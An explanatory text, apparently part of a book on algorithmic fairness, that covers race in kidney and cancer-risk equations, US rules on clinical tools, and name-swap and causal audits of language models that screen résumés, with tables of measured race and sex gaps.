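Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly requires injecting a substance and tracking how quickly the kidneys clear it, so laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A higher creatinine level gives a lower estimate.

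In 2009, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published an equation for estimating kidney filtration that became standard. According to *Kidney function estimation equations*, the group developed it on 8,254 people and validated it on another 3,896. The equation used creatinine, age, sex and race, and multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the group's data, Black participants had higher measured filtration than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the coefficient improved the predictions. The target, measured filtration, was also sound because it is what doctors want to know.

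Race had a large direct effect on the equation's estimates, as measured by a causal test. Changing the race on a laboratory form from white to Black raised the estimate by 15.9%, which could move a patient across an important threshold. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the rate stays below 60, even without other signs of damage. For a Black patient, the coefficient raised an estimate of 52 to 60.3. US patients who are not yet on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their rate falls to 20. A Black patient's estimate fell to 20 only when it would have been 17.3 without the coefficient. If the estimate without the coefficient was falling by 3 a year, the patient started to accumulate waiting time about 11 months later.

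Whether those 11 months were an injustice or a correction depends on the patient's actual filtration rate. On average, the coefficient seems to have been too large. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* says it led to overestimates of Black patients' kidney function, which delayed the management of their disease.

### What removing race changed

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the issue. After ten months of work, it recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new CKD-EPI equation, fitted without race. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it relied mainly on a study led by Lesley Inker. Inker's team compared three ways of estimating filtration with the measured rates of 4,050 people. These are the median errors, in millilitres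 per minute for a standard body size, where a plus sign means that the estimate was too high:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, without the race coefficient | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The new equation's typical error for Black participants is about as large as the old one's but in the opposite direction, and its error for everyone else is larger. The gap between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5, so the new equation is further from calibration by race. Deleting sex from the hiring model had the same drawback.

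The old race coefficient was a direct effect that served partly to cancel an indirect one. Black participants had more creatinine at the same filtration rate, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, so an equation without race underestimates their kidney function. It passes the test of changing the race on the form, but race still affects its errors through creatinine.

The case for the 2021 equation therefore depends on which errors do more harm. An estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis, a referral or a place on the transplant list. One that is too low can cause unnecessary worry and tests, or lead a doctor to withhold a drug or lower its dose. The task force considered these consequences for patients as well as accuracy. All three equations did well by a looser standard of accuracy, with at least 85% of each group's estimates within 30% of the measured rate.

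Later studies found somewhat lower accuracy for Black patients. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled 23 tests of several equations. Those based only on creatinine came within 30% of the measured rate for 82.6% of Black participants and 87.2% of others. Equations that also used cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle, did so for 88.1% of Black participants. Adding cystatin C is probably the best way to resolve the dispute, because if race was standing in for something that distorts creatinine, a second blood test can correct for it in each patient.

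The US coefficient may not fit Black people in other countries. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a study from Amsterdam, compared estimates for several ethnic groups. With the 2009 equation, African Surinamese participants' estimates were 4.6 units higher than those of people of non-African descent, and Ghanaian participants' were 3.2 higher. When race was left out, their estimates were 8.9 and 10.4 units lower. So the choice of formula determined which group appeared to have healthier kidneys. Still, the old and new equations gave the same result on whether someone had kidney disease in about 99% of cases, because most people were far from the threshold.

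The change has had clearer effects on transplants. In January 2023, the US transplant network began requiring hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost because of the race coefficient. In the Philadelphia area, twelve health systems jointly removed race from four clinical tools, including the kidney equation. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients joined the transplant list or moved up it as a result. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) adds that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023. Some of the 63 might have received one that year anyway, and because donated kidneys are scarce, other patients will have waited longer. That is fair if the old order was wrong, but given the table of errors, people could still disagree about how wrong it was.

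### The case for keeping race in some formulas

Using race in an algorithm can also bring Black patients more care. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, make the strongest case for this, using data on colorectal cancer. Doctors often screen people earlier if a relative has had the disease, but medical records contain less reliable family histories for Black patients. The absence of a recorded family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient, and an algorithm that ignores race can't take this into account.

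The study followed 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were more likely to develop colorectal cancer within ten years (1.5% vs. 1.3%) but less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% vs. 8.4%). A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among white participants, but with no detectable difference among Black participants.

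Zink and colleagues then compared two algorithms that used age, sex, family history, screening history and lifestyle. One also used race and let the weight on family history depend on it. The algorithm without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk, while the algorithm with race was better calibrated for both groups. Accuracy hardly changed. Among Black participants, the algorithm without race ranked a random person who developed cancer above a random person who did not 60.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the algorithm with race. But adding race raised the Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The mortgage and COMPAS cases also showed large changes in who was selected despite little change in accuracy.

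Unreliable family histories probably explain only a small part of that rise. Among people with no reported family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than white participants. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants really had an affected relative, the same share as white participants reported, but only 5.9% reported one. About 2.7% of the Black participants without a reported history would then have an unreported one. If having an affected relative raised their risk as much as it did for white participants, the average risk in this group would be only about 2% higher. The rest of the 38% must have other causes, and Zink and colleagues mention screening, access to care and the environment.

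A more general form of their argument still holds. If race predicts a risk that the other inputs miss, leaving it out can deny screening to people who need it, whatever the reason for the difference in risk. The same reasoning supported the kidney coefficient, but there including race had the opposite effect on care. A hospital therefore can't tell from a good argument about prediction whether using race will help or harm Black patients, because that depends on what doctors do in response to a higher number.

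Whether adding race helps also depends on the target, meaning the outcome the algorithm predicts. Adding race to the cost algorithm would have corrected nothing, because the algorithm already predicted Black patients' costs well. Zink and colleagues accept that race adjustments may fail when the target is biased, and that better records would be preferable.

### The case against

One objection is that race is a crude measure. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* points out that social categories of race correspond poorly to genetic ancestry. A Brazilian consensus statement, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in clinical practice*, adds that it was unclear how to apply the kidney coefficient to people who identify as multiracial, decline to give their race, or are classified by staff according to skin tone or hair. A patient with one Black parent could have an estimate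 of 52 or 60 depending on the recorded race.

The colorectal algorithm also faces an objection from equal treatment. A white patient just below its screening threshold might have been above it if they had been Black and given the same answers. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's reading of the law, this is disparate treatment, even though using race makes the predictions more accurate and directs screening to a group with more cancer. A hospital could avoid the conflict by measuring whatever race stands in for, as with cystatin C, but no single test will measure a mixture of poor access, poor records and environmental risks.

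A growing number of medical specialties and institutions are moving away from race-based tools anyway, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

### Auditing with a graph learned from data

A hospital needs a causal graph to separate the path through illness from the path through access. Clinical records contain dozens of variables, so the hospital may want to let software infer the graph, as Rho and colleagues did for COMPAS. Many such programs link only the pairs of variables that stay correlated no matter which other variables are held fixed.

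Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, tried four of these programs on the records of 299 patients with heart failure, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. They had also drawn a graph by hand with the help of a clinical expert. The programs found between 6 and 10 of the graph's 27 links between variables.

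They then estimated the effects of gender on death using the expert's graph and one of the learned graphs:

| | Expert's graph | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −6.9% | +3.2% |
| Indirect effect | −4.5% | +5.0% |

Both effects change sign. In the learned graph, the only remaining mediator is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The other former mediators become confounders, so their contributions move from the indirect effect to the spurious part. With so few patients, a program can easily miss a weak connection and leave out an arrow, which amounts to a strong assumption that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

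The estimates are extremely noisy, which makes the reversal less striking. Under the expert's graph, the standard deviations of both effects exceeded 39 percentage points, so neither sign means much. The expert's graph is also an unreliable benchmark, because it reflects one person's judgement and contains loops, which the standard methods do not allow. People argued openly over the arrows in the Berkeley graph, but a hospital that runs one program on a small dataset may not realise that another graph would reverse its finding.

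### US rules on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools" in section 92.210 of a new rule. The term covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. The rule does not ban race as an input, but hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use protected attributes as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

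A search for such inputs would find the 2009 kidney equation but miss the cost algorithm, which did not use race. The general prohibition on discrimination covers both. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the 2024 rule only where it extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The other provisions remain in force (Federal Register notice, 2026).

On 23 July 2026, HHS announced that its regulations under a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, would no longer recognise disparate impact, with immediate effect. Title VI prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The cost algorithm's makers left race out and apparently did not foresee the result, so a claim that they intended to discriminate would be weak. According to LeadingAge, an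 association of providers of services for older people, the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so hospitals may argue that the same limit should apply to Section 1557.

The new regulations also drop a provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach groups they had served poorly. A hospital that used race to offer cancer screening to more Black patients can no longer rely on that provision.

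Hospitals may also soon know less about the predictive tools they buy. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health-record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended use, training data and performance. HHS removed this requirement in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule published on 28 October 2026 that starts to take effect in late December. A hospital will then have to ask the vendor whether a "health risk" score really predicts costs.

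## Language models that screen résumés

Employers increasingly use large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text that follow written instructions, to read entire résumés. Anyone can test how race affects the 2009 kidney equation's estimate by changing the race entry, one of its four inputs. Résumés have no race entry, so researchers test the language models by changing the applicant's name instead. Social scientists first developed these experiments, called name-swap audits, to study human employers.

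### Names assigned at random

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. They randomly gave one résumé of each kind a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Résumés with white-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with one for every 15 for those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did.

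Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger experiment for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US companies. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, which is 9% of the Black applicants' contact rate. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Men and women heard back equally often on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

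Neither experiment needed a causal graph to measure the effect of a name. Among real applicants, names go together with schools, neighbourhoods and work histories, so an analyst would have to find every variable that influences both the name and the callback. Here a random draw chose the name. Nothing else could influence it, so there can be no confounder. If Y(n) is the employer's response to an application with name n, the difference in callback rates estimates

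E[Y(white-sounding name)] − E[Y(Black-sounding name)]

whatever goes on in the employer's head. One employer may dislike Black applicants and another may guess from the name that an applicant is less reliable, and both reactions are part of the effect. Changing a name is also a definite intervention, so the audit avoids the dispute from the Berkeley case over whether race can be a cause.

The method assumes that the applications don't affect each other. If an employer has one interview slot and gives it to Emily, Lakisha loses it partly because Emily also applied. The gap can then be larger than the name's effect on an application that arrives alone.

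### Fourteen models and one prompt

A researcher can give a language model the same résumé under two names, in separate requests, and compare the answers, whereas a person who has read Emily's résumé can't read it afresh as Lakisha's. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on fourteen models. They built four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name.

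Gao and colleagues prompted each model to act as a hiring manager. They gave it the firm, job title, location and date of the advertisement, along with one candidate's profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to call the candidate back. They set every model to pick its most probable answer to minimize the role of chance in the results.

Only pairs with two different answers carry information about the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from May 2023, answered yes only to the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only to the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If names made no systematic difference, the split pairs would favour each group about equally often. McNemar's test checks this, with b and c as the numbers of split pairs that favour each group:

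χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, this is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

These are the results for seven of the fourteen models. A positive gap favours white-sounding or male names, and gaps are in percentage points:

| Model | Released | Share of yes answers (race test) | Race gap | Pairs with two different answers (race test) | Sex gap |
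|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

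GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. (Two of the nine lose significance after a correction for testing so many models.)

The test for sex covered thirteen models, with 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap.

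Gao and colleagues suggest that the training companies use to adjust a model's behaviour, after it has learnt from raw text, first overcorrected the old bias and has since moved towards neutrality. That is possible, but the audit included only one model from before 2024, and the newest model tested, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, still favours Black-sounding names by 1.6 points. The audit doesn't cover models released since then.

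The same gap in percentage points can also be a large or small relative difference, depending on how many candidates the model accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nearly everyone, so its 2.12-point gap gave candidates with white-sounding names only about 2% more callbacks, but the model rejected candidates with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only a quarter of candidates, so its 5.80-point gap gave women about a quarter more callbacks than men. As with the hiring model's threshold, the size of the gap itself depends partly on how many people the model accepts.

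GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of the profiles in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although the researchers used the same prompt and built the profiles the same way. Something other than the names evidently changed its answers a great deal.

GPT-5.4-mini has no significant gap for race or sex, but the column of split pairs shows that its two answers differed in 7.4% of the race pairs, a higher rate than GPT-3.5-turbo's. The differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. A small average gap would not help an applicant who lost a callback this way, and under counterfactual fairness, applied to names, every such pair would be a violation. However, a researcher would have to run the same name twice to find out how many of these differences were due to the name.

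### Why other studies find different gaps

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied models that summarize a résumé for someone else to judge, and collected nearly a million summaries from four models. They put each résumé under eight names, which suggested women and men from four racial or ethnic groups, and ran each name twice. The first three sentences of a summary had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant fitted the job.

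The facts and average tone of the summaries stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the emphasis of the fourth sentence occasionally changed. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, a summary under an Asian woman's name mentioned "the ability to direct staff", while the summary under a Black man's name listed "staff management".

Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. When these models read the résumés themselves, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, the group differences disappeared, so a group-level audit would have shown an improvement. But scores for the same applicant varied more. The share of applicants whose eight scores differed by at least two points rose from 5.4% to 14.0%. With the full summary, the share was 5.9%, so including the factual sentences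 removed most of the extra variation.

Much of the variation in wording also occurred when the name stayed the same. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a name swap produced an extreme change in the fourth sentence, the researchers also found an extreme change when they ran the same name again. A name swap therefore mostly changes judgements that were already unstable. Employers can find these cases without knowing anyone's race or sex by running each application twice, and can send the unstable ones to a person.

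One study of salary estimates found a gap in favour of men, even with a model that Gao and colleagues had found to favour women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate the applicant's salary, both in the role of an ordinary recruiter and in that of a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. In the ordinary recruiter role, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 a year more for the male versions. Differences by race were less consistent.

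The difference in the models' tasks may explain part of the conflict. A salary estimate predicts what someone will earn. Women earn less than comparable men, so an accurate prediction would reproduce that gap, just as the hiring model reproduced its managers' preference. A decision to accept or reject someone can depend more on how a company has trained the model to handle discrimination.

The male and female résumés differed in more than names. The male versions included "he/him", a title such as Mr., and descriptions such as "technical lead", while the female versions included descriptions such as "people manager". To separate these cues, Keita and colleagues made additional versions of 300 résumés, pairing male names, titles and pronouns with the female descriptions, and female names, titles and pronouns with the male descriptions. They tested four models in both roles. The male descriptions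 raised the salary estimate in all eight cases, while the male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

Whether the rest of the gap is an effect of sex depends on what the descriptions reflect. If women and men with the same career tend to describe themselves differently, the wording is a mediator, and the larger gap is closer to what real applicants would face. If "technical lead" gives an employer accurate information about the job a person did, the two versions no longer have equal qualifications.

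According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Gao and colleagues used a prompt with almost no context, so the small gaps they found may not carry over to a real employer's system. To know how its own screener behaves, an employer would have to test it with the employer's own instructions and job descriptions.

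### What a name reveals besides race

A name also suggests a person's age, education, income and citizenship. Suppose employers ignore race but call back 10% of applicants whose names suggest well-educated parents and 6% of the others. If 80% of the white-sounding names on a researcher's list suggest well-educated parents but only 30% of the Black-sounding ones do, the researcher will find a callback gap of 2 percentage points (4 × 0.5), all of it due to class.

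Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check whether employers were responding to the social class that names suggest. They found little relationship between callbacks for a first name and the education of mothers who had chosen it. They had also assigned addresses at random, and a better neighbourhood raised callbacks no more for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. If employers had mainly been concerned about class, a good address should have reassured them most about applicants with Black-sounding names. These checks are fairly convincing for the employers and names in that experiment, but a language model may have learned other associations, so researchers would need to repeat the checks for each model and list of names.

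A model could also react to the form of a name, such as its length, instead of its associations. Nghiem and colleagues found no sign that differences in length mattered for the extreme changes in wording. Two names from the same racial group were usually less likely to produce such a change than two names from different groups, which suggests that the models responded to the names' associations.

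Researchers choose distinctive names so that readers will recognise the group. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped the ones that people misread. Their result therefore describes the effect of a strongly Black-sounding name, which many Black applicants do not have. White-sounding names may not be distinctive enough. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind a full profile, the models identified the Black versions almost every time but the white versions only 8% of the time. When they failed, they mostly answered that they could not tell. For those models, the comparison may be between a Black applicant and an applicant of unknown race.

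A larger limitation is that a name swap keeps the qualifications the same, so it can't detect any effect of race or sex that passes through them. The invented firm's averaged model would pass a name-swap audit perfectly, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the firm hires 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If the firm had offered the qualifying course mainly to men, the audit would detect none of this injustice.

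### PopResume and the two paths

To study effects that operate through qualifications, researchers need résumés whose qualifications differ between groups as they do in real life. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 such résumés for five occupations: nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They took combinations of sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, and estimated years of experience from a survey that follows people's careers. They drew first names to match each person's sex and age, and surnames to match their race. They then used fixed rules to turn each record into a résumé.

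Language models scored the résumés from 0 to 100 for suitability. Yu and colleagues divided the effect of sex or race on the score into a direct effect and two indirect effects. One indirect effect passes through education and experience, which they treat as business necessity. The other passes through name and address, which they treat as proxies and call redlining.

The two indirect effects can depend on which one the analyst calculates first. Suppose the average score is 70 with women's qualifications and women's names and addresses, 74 with men's qualifications only, 69 with men's names and addresses only, and 71 with both. Men's qualifications add 4 points if the analyst changes them first (74 − 70) but 2 points if they come second (71 − 69). Yu and colleagues take the average, 3 points. By the same method, the effect through name and address is −2, and the two add up to the difference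 between 71 and 70. (Their full definition also allows qualifications to depend on name and address, or the reverse.)

The mixed averages, such as the score with men's qualifications and women's names, don't appear in the data, so Yu and colleagues estimate them with a two-part method. One part predicts a résumé's score from its contents and averages the predictions over the required mixture. The other gives extra weight to existing résumés that resemble the mixture. The method uses the weighted prediction errors to correct the averaged predictions, which leaves an error that depends on the product of the two parts' errors. The estimate is therefore right if either part is right, and usually only very slightly wrong if both are slightly wrong. Yu and colleagues fit each part on four-fifths of the résumés, apply it to the remaining fifth, and repeat this for each fifth, so that no résumé helps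 to predict its own score.

They tested four models on text and four on images of résumés, with and without a photograph. With five occupations and two attributes, this made 120 cases, in which they describe five patterns. A case can show more than one. The table gives an example of each, in points out of 100, where a positive number favours white or male applicants:

| Pattern | Cases | Example | Direct | Through name and address | Through qualifications | Total |
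|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé states neither race nor sex | 49 of 80 | Race, nurses, GPT-4o-mini | −0.31 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.19 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 | Sex, labourers, Mistral-7B | −2.43 | 2.43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qualifications only | 6 of 120 | Race, labourers, GPT-4o-mini | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Name and address only | 6 of 120 | Race, developers, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | −0.06 | −0.75 | 0.05 | −0.77 |
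| Both indirect paths | 53 of 120 | Race, accountants, GPT-4o-mini | 0.02 | −1.12 | 1.22 | 0.12 |

In the last example, white accountants score 1.22 points higher because of their education and experience, while non-white accountants score 1.12 points higher because of their names and addresses. The total gap of 0.12 points is not statistically significant, so an auditor who compared average scores would see almost no difference. A name-swap audit would probably find a preference for non-white names, as Gao and colleagues did with the same model. If the employer responded by hiding names and addresses, the gap in favour of white applicants would grow to about 1.2 points. Whether this made the screener fairer would depend on whether the extra points for qualifications were justified.

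### Problems with the split

The direct effects are hard to interpret. The rules for generating a text résumé use only the person's age, education, experience, name and state. Once these are fixed, changing the person's sex does not change the text, so the direct effect should be zero. Yu and colleagues attribute the nonzero results to models inferring sex or race from other details, such as names, but an effect through the name is part of the path through name and address, not the direct effect.

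A more likely explanation is that the estimator used simplified data. To make the calculation stable, Yu and colleagues sorted first names into a few categories by typical sex and age, states into four regions, and seven levels of education into three. Suppose, in the middle education category, 80% of the women and 60% of the men have a bachelor's degree, and the rest have a shorter associate's degree. If a model gives 10 more points for a bachelor's degree, women in this category score 2 points higher than men on average (10 × 0.2). The estimator uses only the category, so it counts the 2 points as an effect of sex.

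First names also nearly determine sex. Separating their effects requires data on women with typically male names, and there are very few. For accountants scored by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the estimated direct effect is 5.3 points in favour of men and the estimated effect through name and address is 6.2 points in favour of women, although the total effect is only 1.1 points. Estimates are often large and opposite in sign when the data can hardly distinguish two variables, which may explain some of the cancellation in the table.

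Since the researchers write the résumés themselves, they could avoid much of the problem by putting a man's name and state on a woman's résumé and having the model score it again. They could also test the estimator on a model with a known bias, which Yu and colleagues leave for future work.

Direct effects are more meaningful when the résumé includes a photograph, which shows a person's apparent sex and race. In 8 of 20 comparisons, adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect. For construction labourers scored by InternVL2-8B, the direct effect in favour of men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. The photographs came from an image generator and may have differed in other ways, such as hairstyle or glasses, but an increase that large is a good reason to leave photographs out.

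How Yu and colleagues sort variables into two paths is also open to question, and they call it only one plausible choice. They count education as a business necessity in every occupation, including construction labour. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court rejected that assumption about a high-school diploma. Years of experience are more clearly relevant, but if past employers turned away women or Black applicants, a shorter work history partly reflects that discrimination.

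The "redlining" path runs through the applicant's address, which can be a proxy for race. But these résumés give only the state, which is a much weaker indicator of race than a neighbourhood, and an employer may have an ordinary reason to prefer someone who already lives in the same state. For a job that requires attendance, an auditor could reasonably move the state to the legitimate path, which would change the estimates without any change in the model.

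Finally, the census data describe people who already work in each occupation, not everyone who applies. Suppose employers have demanded more experience from Black accountants than from white ones. The Black accountants they hired will be better qualified than Black applicants in general, and the résumés will understate the gap between the Black and white applicants a screener would actually see. The women who applied to engineering in the Berkeley example were a select group for a similar reason.

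### Auditing a ranking from outside

Many screening systems rank applicants, and an outside auditor may have only the finished ranking and the applicants' data, with no way to submit altered résumés. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this situation in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*. They remove the parts of the ranking and the protected attribute that the job-relevant features can predict, then measure the strength of the association between the remainders on a scale from 0 to 1.

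To judge whether the association could be chance, the researchers replace the real attribute with 1,000 artificial versions. Each version depends on the job-relevant features in the same way as the real attribute but has no further connection to the ranking. If hardly any version is as strongly associated with the ranking as the real attribute is, the researchers conclude that the ranking depends on the attribute in a way the features don't explain. When they replaced the attribute with random noise, their test correctly found no influence, while two established tests gave false positives.

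Ferrara and colleagues combine this with a simpler test that ignores the features. If sex is unrelated to the ranking in both tests, they conclude that it has no influence. If it is related only in the simpler test, they take its influence to be indirect. If it is related in both, they take its influence to be direct. They describe the fourth combination, in which sex is related to the ranking only after accounting for the features, as causally impossible.

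*PopResume* reports that GPT-4o-mini's scores for accountants are almost unrelated to race overall, but that among applicants with equal qualifications, names and addresses favour non-white applicants. The proof overlooks this possibility because it does not account for influences that cancel each other, which the faithfulness assumption from the first section would rule out. An auditor who dismissed this combination as an error would miss the pattern that makes a causal test useful.

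The test also assumes that the ranking uses no information besides the recorded features and the protected attribute. As with the missing job questions in COMPAS, any other input that differs between the groups will look like a direct effect. This assumption is hard to meet for résumés, because a language model reads the free text and an auditor usually has only a few columns of data.

### Even-handed and still wrong

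In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ranked 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs. They repeated the ranking with signals of sex, age, residence, language or disability added to the résumés. Of 90 checks, 86 passed, including every one that compared groups, and none failed outright.

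Three of the four warnings came from a measure of ranking quality, which is higher when suitable candidates are near the top. One of them concerned the neutral résumés, so the ranking was mediocre even before anyone added a signal. Yashwant and colleagues had assigned the label "suitable" by a fixed pattern to demonstrate their method, so the result is not evidence about a real product. But it illustrates how a system can pass an audit of its treatment of groups while doing its main job poorly.

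Some of the passes also came from lenient checks. Depending on the signal, about 8% to 16% of the candidates in the neutral top ten dropped out of it. But the check counted moves into or out of the top ten as a share of all 100 candidates, most of whom were never near it, so the reported rate was only 1.6% to 3.2%.

A model can pass every name-swap test and still fail to predict job performance. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would do a job well, and a screener ranks all 100 by their number of previous employers, which is unrelated to performance. Changing a name never changes a rank, but a shortlist of 20 will contain about 4 good applicants, the same as a random draw. If men list more employers than women, the screener also favours men, through a mediator that no business need can justify. An employer could detect the failure to predict performance by comparing the rankings with how well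 people later do the job, but it can only observe this for the people it hired.

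## Admissions rules designed to remove the effect of race

The audits in the previous sections measure how race or sex affects an existing system's decisions. A designer can also build a new rule so that race has no effect on its decisions. The best-known studies of such rules use the example of university admissions. The university has to predict how well applicants will do, but their race may have influenced the grades and test scores used for the prediction.

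### Predicting first-year law grades

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) predict law students' average first-year grade, using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The survey records that grade and each student's race, sex, undergraduate grades and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT).

In their causal graph, race and sex have arrows to undergraduate grades, the LSAT score and first-year grades. An unrecorded variable, which they call knowledge, has arrows to the same three, but race and sex do not influence it. Let X be race and sex, W the applicant's grades and LSAT score, and Y the prediction. Counterfactual fairness requires that

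P(Y(x1) = y | X = x0, W = w) = P(Y(x0) = y | X = x0, W = w)

for every applicant and every alternative x1. The left side describes the prediction that this applicant would get with a different race or sex, and the right side describes the prediction they get now.

Calculating a counterfactual takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose white applicants average 36 on the LSAT and Black applicants 28, and race lowers every Black applicant's score by the same 8 points. A Black applicant scores 32. In abduction, the analyst infers the part of the score that race does not explain, which is the 4 points above the Black average. In action, the analyst changes the applicant's race to white and keeps the 4 points. In prediction, the analyst recalculates everything that race influences, which gives an LSAT score of 40. A prediction based only on the 4 points is counterfactually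 fair because it stays the same when race changes, while a prediction based on the LSAT score would change.

One of Kusner and colleagues' fair predictors, Fair Add, works this way. It subtracts the estimated effects of race and sex from undergraduate grades and LSAT scores and uses what is left. The other, Fair K, uses an estimate of the applicant's knowledge. The table compares them with two ordinary predictors by root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of an error, in units of standardised grades:

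| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Grades and LSAT minus the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. These increases could cancel much of the benefit of making predictions, because the full model is not very accurate either. Measuring that benefit requires a predictor that gives everyone the average grade, which the comparison leaves out. If that predictor had an error of 0.95, for example, the full model would improve on it by 0.077 and Fair K by only 0.021, so Fair K would have lost nearly three-quarters of the benefit.

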